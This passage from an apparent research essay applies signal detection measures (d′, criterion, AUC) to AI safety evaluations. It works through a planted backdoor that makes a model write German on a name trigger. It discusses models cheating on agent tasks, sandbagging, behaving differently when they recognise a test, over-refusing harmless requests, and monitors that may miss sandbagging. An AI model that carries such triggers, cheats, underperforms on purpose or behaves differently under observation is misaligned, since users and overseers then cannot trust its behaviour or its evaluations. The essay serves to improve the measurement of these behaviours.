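| **Near-trigger prompts** | 0.92 | 0.12 | 2.58 (2.39 to 2.77) | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.02) |

The intervals come from the standard error of d′:

SE² = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of triggered and untriggered prompts, and φ is the height of the normal curve. The standard error of c is half as large. The log-linear rule would lower the first d′ only from 4.28 to 4.26, since no cell is empty. Repeated prompts would matter more. If the developer had used a tenth as many prompts and run each ten times, with a ρ of 0.3, the first interval for d′ would be 3.80 to 4.77.

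The two intervals for d′ are far apart, and disposition strength (−c) changes from −0.74 to 0.12. The model appears precise and biased against writing German when compared with ordinary prompts, but much less precise and slightly biased toward German when compared with near-trigger prompts. Neither description is more correct, so a report that gives d′ or c without naming the control set is incomplete.

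An operator might object that harm depends on the raw rates. If a million requests include 100 that mention Ada Quill and 10,000 that are similar but don't mention her, the operator can expect about 92 German answers to the first group, 1,200 to the second and 1,980 to the rest. She can calculate these figures without d′, and any report should include the counts she needs to do so.

The two quantities are useful for comparing a model before and after a change. Suppose hits fall from 460 to 300 after the developer retrains the model. If near-trigger false alarms fall from 120 to 10, d′ is still 2.58 and c has risen to 1.04. The model distinguishes the name from similar names as well as before, but is less likely to show the backdoored behavior in response to any of them. If false alarms fall only to 60, d′ has fallen to 1.81, so the retraining has also weakened the behavior's association with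 the name itself.

In the first case, signal detection theory predicts that anything that increases the model's tendency to write German, such as an unrelated round of fine-tuning, could bring back most of the backdoor. The drop in hit rate to 60% is not enough on its own to make this prediction. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a planted backdoor, so for now it is a reason to collect the data rather than a proven benefit of doing so.

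Control sets also cost money, but a set can be smaller when its prompts produce false alarms more often. In this example, 300 near-trigger prompts would give about as precise an estimate of their d′ as the 5,000 ordinary prompts give of theirs, because a rate of 12% produces many more false alarms to count than a rate of 0.2%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a similar principle to shorten safety benchmarks. A question reveals most about a model that has about an even chance of passing it, so they chose each new question based on the model's earlier answers. About ten questions were enough to recover the scores on several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

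An operator needs ordinary prompts to estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since prompts chosen this way are deliberately unusual. Ordinary prompts are usually easy to obtain, and many evaluators already run a standard set through every model.

### Getting more than one point on the curve

The intervals in the worked example assume normal curves of equal width. To test that, the developer can record a graded score for each prompt, such as the probability of a German answer, and apply several cutoffs. Suppose a cutoff of 50% reproduces her original counts, and she also tries a stricter and a looser one:

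| Cutoff for counting an answer as German | Hits in 500 | Near-trigger false alarms in 1,000 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 400 | 30 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| **50%** | 460 | 120 | 2.58 | −0.12 |
| **10%** | 486 | 300 | 2.44 | −0.69 |

d′ falls steadily from row to row, whereas it would stay the same, apart from chance variation, if the curves had equal width. The three points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.79 on z-score axes, so the evidence for triggered prompts is about 1.3 times as spread out as the evidence for near-trigger ones. She can report either d_a, which allows for unequal widths and is about 2.6 for the whole ROC curve, or the AUC, which is about 0.97.

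Graded scores also reduce the problem of zero counts. Hautus recommends confidence ratings for this reason, since at least some cutoffs will usually produce false alarms, and the experimenter can merge a category that has no false alarms with a neighboring one.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* describes a way to score answers without sampling them. The model processes a fixed answer that the researcher supplies, and the software records the probability of each word. A developer could do this with a German and an English answer to the same question and compare their probabilities. The result wouldn't depend on temperature, but it would depend on which answers she wrote. If she can't see probabilities, she could run each prompt 20 times and use the share of German answers as a rougher score.

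The study's 95% intervals are another reason to prefer AUC to d_a. For Mistral at the lowest temperature, the fitted d_a is 1.86 (1.51 to 4.55) and the AUC is 0.620 (0.610 to 0.629). If the curves were normal, an AUC of 0.620 would correspond to a d_a of only 0.43, so the fitted value must depend heavily on parts of the curve that the data hardly cover. The fitted d_a also changed with how the scores were grouped. Across temperatures, Mistral's d_a ranged from 1.68 to 2.15 with groups of equal width and from 1.45 to 1.59 with groups of equal size, while the AUC was stable.

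AUC may well be enough to describe discrimination, but it can't replace the criterion. The three cutoffs in the invented evaluation lie on the same curve and so share an AUC, yet their false alarm rates range from 3% to 30%. A report that gave H, F and AUC for each control set would lose little by omitting d′, provided the AUC came from graded scores.

If the report includes the counts at each cutoff, readers who doubt the normal curves and prefer a threshold model can fit their own.

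### What a report would contain

The table lists what a reader needs to calculate both quantities and judge how far to trust them. Many of the items have counterparts in medicine's STARD checklist.

| | Backdoor report | Sandbagging report |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The exact phrase or feature, and where it appears in the prompt | What signals a test, such as an explicit notice, a stated objective or a familiar benchmark |
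| **Target behavior** | The scoring rule, with incoherent answers counted separately | Failure on questions the model can answer, and how the tester established that it can |
| **Control sets** | Ordinary prompts and near-trigger prompts | Matching tasks from real or realistic use, and which model wrote the transcripts |
| **Counts** | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each control set | The same, with recognition of the test measured separately if possible |
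| **Sampling** | Number of prompts, samples per prompt, temperature and system prompt | The same |
| **Estimates** | d′ and −c for each control set, with intervals, any correction for zeros and an upper limit for F | The same, plus hit and false alarm rates for any monitor or auditor |
| **Shape of the curve** | Counts at several cutoffs, or AUC | The same, if the tester has graded scores |

The sandbagging column is harder to fill in, especially if the developer has no reliable estimate of the model's full capability. She can still report how much the score changes between matched conditions, without calling the difference sandbagging.

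### How current reports compare

Developers rely on safety evaluations for decisions such as whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. It describes such an evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Propensity is close to disposition strength, which a single rate can't isolate.

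The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks in 78 reports on individual models, and its front page gives one rate per benchmark. For reward hacking, that rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

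A single rate reasonably summarizes how often a model cheats in these scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the cheating depends on a cue. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. In the first case, the model would have something like an unplanned trigger, and anyone whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average.

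The average also depends strongly on individual scenarios. One scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points to the average, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Running the scenarios more often would not change that. Even if Gray Swan had drawn its 25 scenarios at random from real work, it would have had a 5% chance of missing a type of task that makes up 11% of the total. With results for each scenario, readers could see whether a ranking depends on just one or two scenarios.

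For misuse, the tracker gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. On chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These are miss rates if refusing is the behavior and a harmful request is the signal. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, so a reader also needs the refusal rate on harmless requests.

This matters in practice because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models across benchmarks and found correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless requests that look harmful. Much of the difference between models on such benchmarks therefore seems to be a difference in criterion. Two models with miss rates of 1.4% and 5.7% could discriminate equally well if the second refused fewer harmless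 requests.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, also report whether the model recognizes tests. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. A judge model rates each transcript from 1 to 10 using readings of the model's internal state, and transcripts rated 6 or higher count toward the share. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

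This score combines recognizing a test with acting on that recognition. Its rise from 35% to 43% could mean that Mythos 5.2 recognizes more tests than Mythos 5.1, or that it recognizes as many but acts on that recognition more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on behavior. If Anthropic published how many transcripts received each score on the ten-point scale, both in audits and in comparable real use, readers could draw an ROC curve from up to nine cutoffs. The judge's mistakes would also affect that curve.

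In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the stages separately. It reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that awareness of evaluations had so far had only modest effects on behavior. Hit and false alarm rates for each stage would provide measurements that Anthropic could repeat in later cards.

A zero is harder to interpret when it comes from a monitor. In a September 2026 card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging. If a monitor checks n independent completions, finds no sandbagging, and would catch a share s of any that occurred, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(n × s). For a million completions, the limit is 0.0003% if the monitor catches all sandbagging and 0.03% if it catches only 1%. Sandbagging can look exactly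 like an honest mistake, so s could be low. A developer could estimate s by running the monitor on model organisms known to sandbag.

Comparing the same task with and without a sign of testing gives more direct evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes this comparison using a task that tempted models to cheat. One version added a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. In the table below, the trigger is the absence of that sentence, and the target behavior is taking a shortcut. The last two columns are calculated from the post's rates.

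| | Cheats without the sentence (H) | Cheats with it (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 57% | 53% | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 34% | 7% | 1.06 | 0.94 |

Fable 5.2 is less inclined to cheat than its predecessor and distinguishes the two conditions far better. A tester who always included the sentence would see cheating fall from 53% to 7%. Without the sentence, the drop is much smaller, from 57% to 34%. The post describes the result as very tentative. It covers one task and one added sentence, partly because such runs are expensive.

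The same post shows how an average can hide where a model cheats. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the author's benchmark, but the rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and only two produced a substantial number of cases.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models on safety evaluations and on similar decisions in production, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations. We would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when they think someone is watching, so a report has to state the direction of a difference as well as its size.

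Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between two success rates. This is easy to understand but has the same weakness as H − F. The gaps from 50% to 55% and from 94% to 99% are both five points, but d′ is 0.13 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Publishing both rates and the number of decisions would let readers calculate either measure.

Their results also affect what a sandbagging report should name as the trigger. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the rate substantially, and a correct objective moved it in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behavior both announced a benchmark and described it as measuring agent behavior. Running the same task with only the announcement would show whether Fable 5.2 was responding to being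 tested or to what the test measured.
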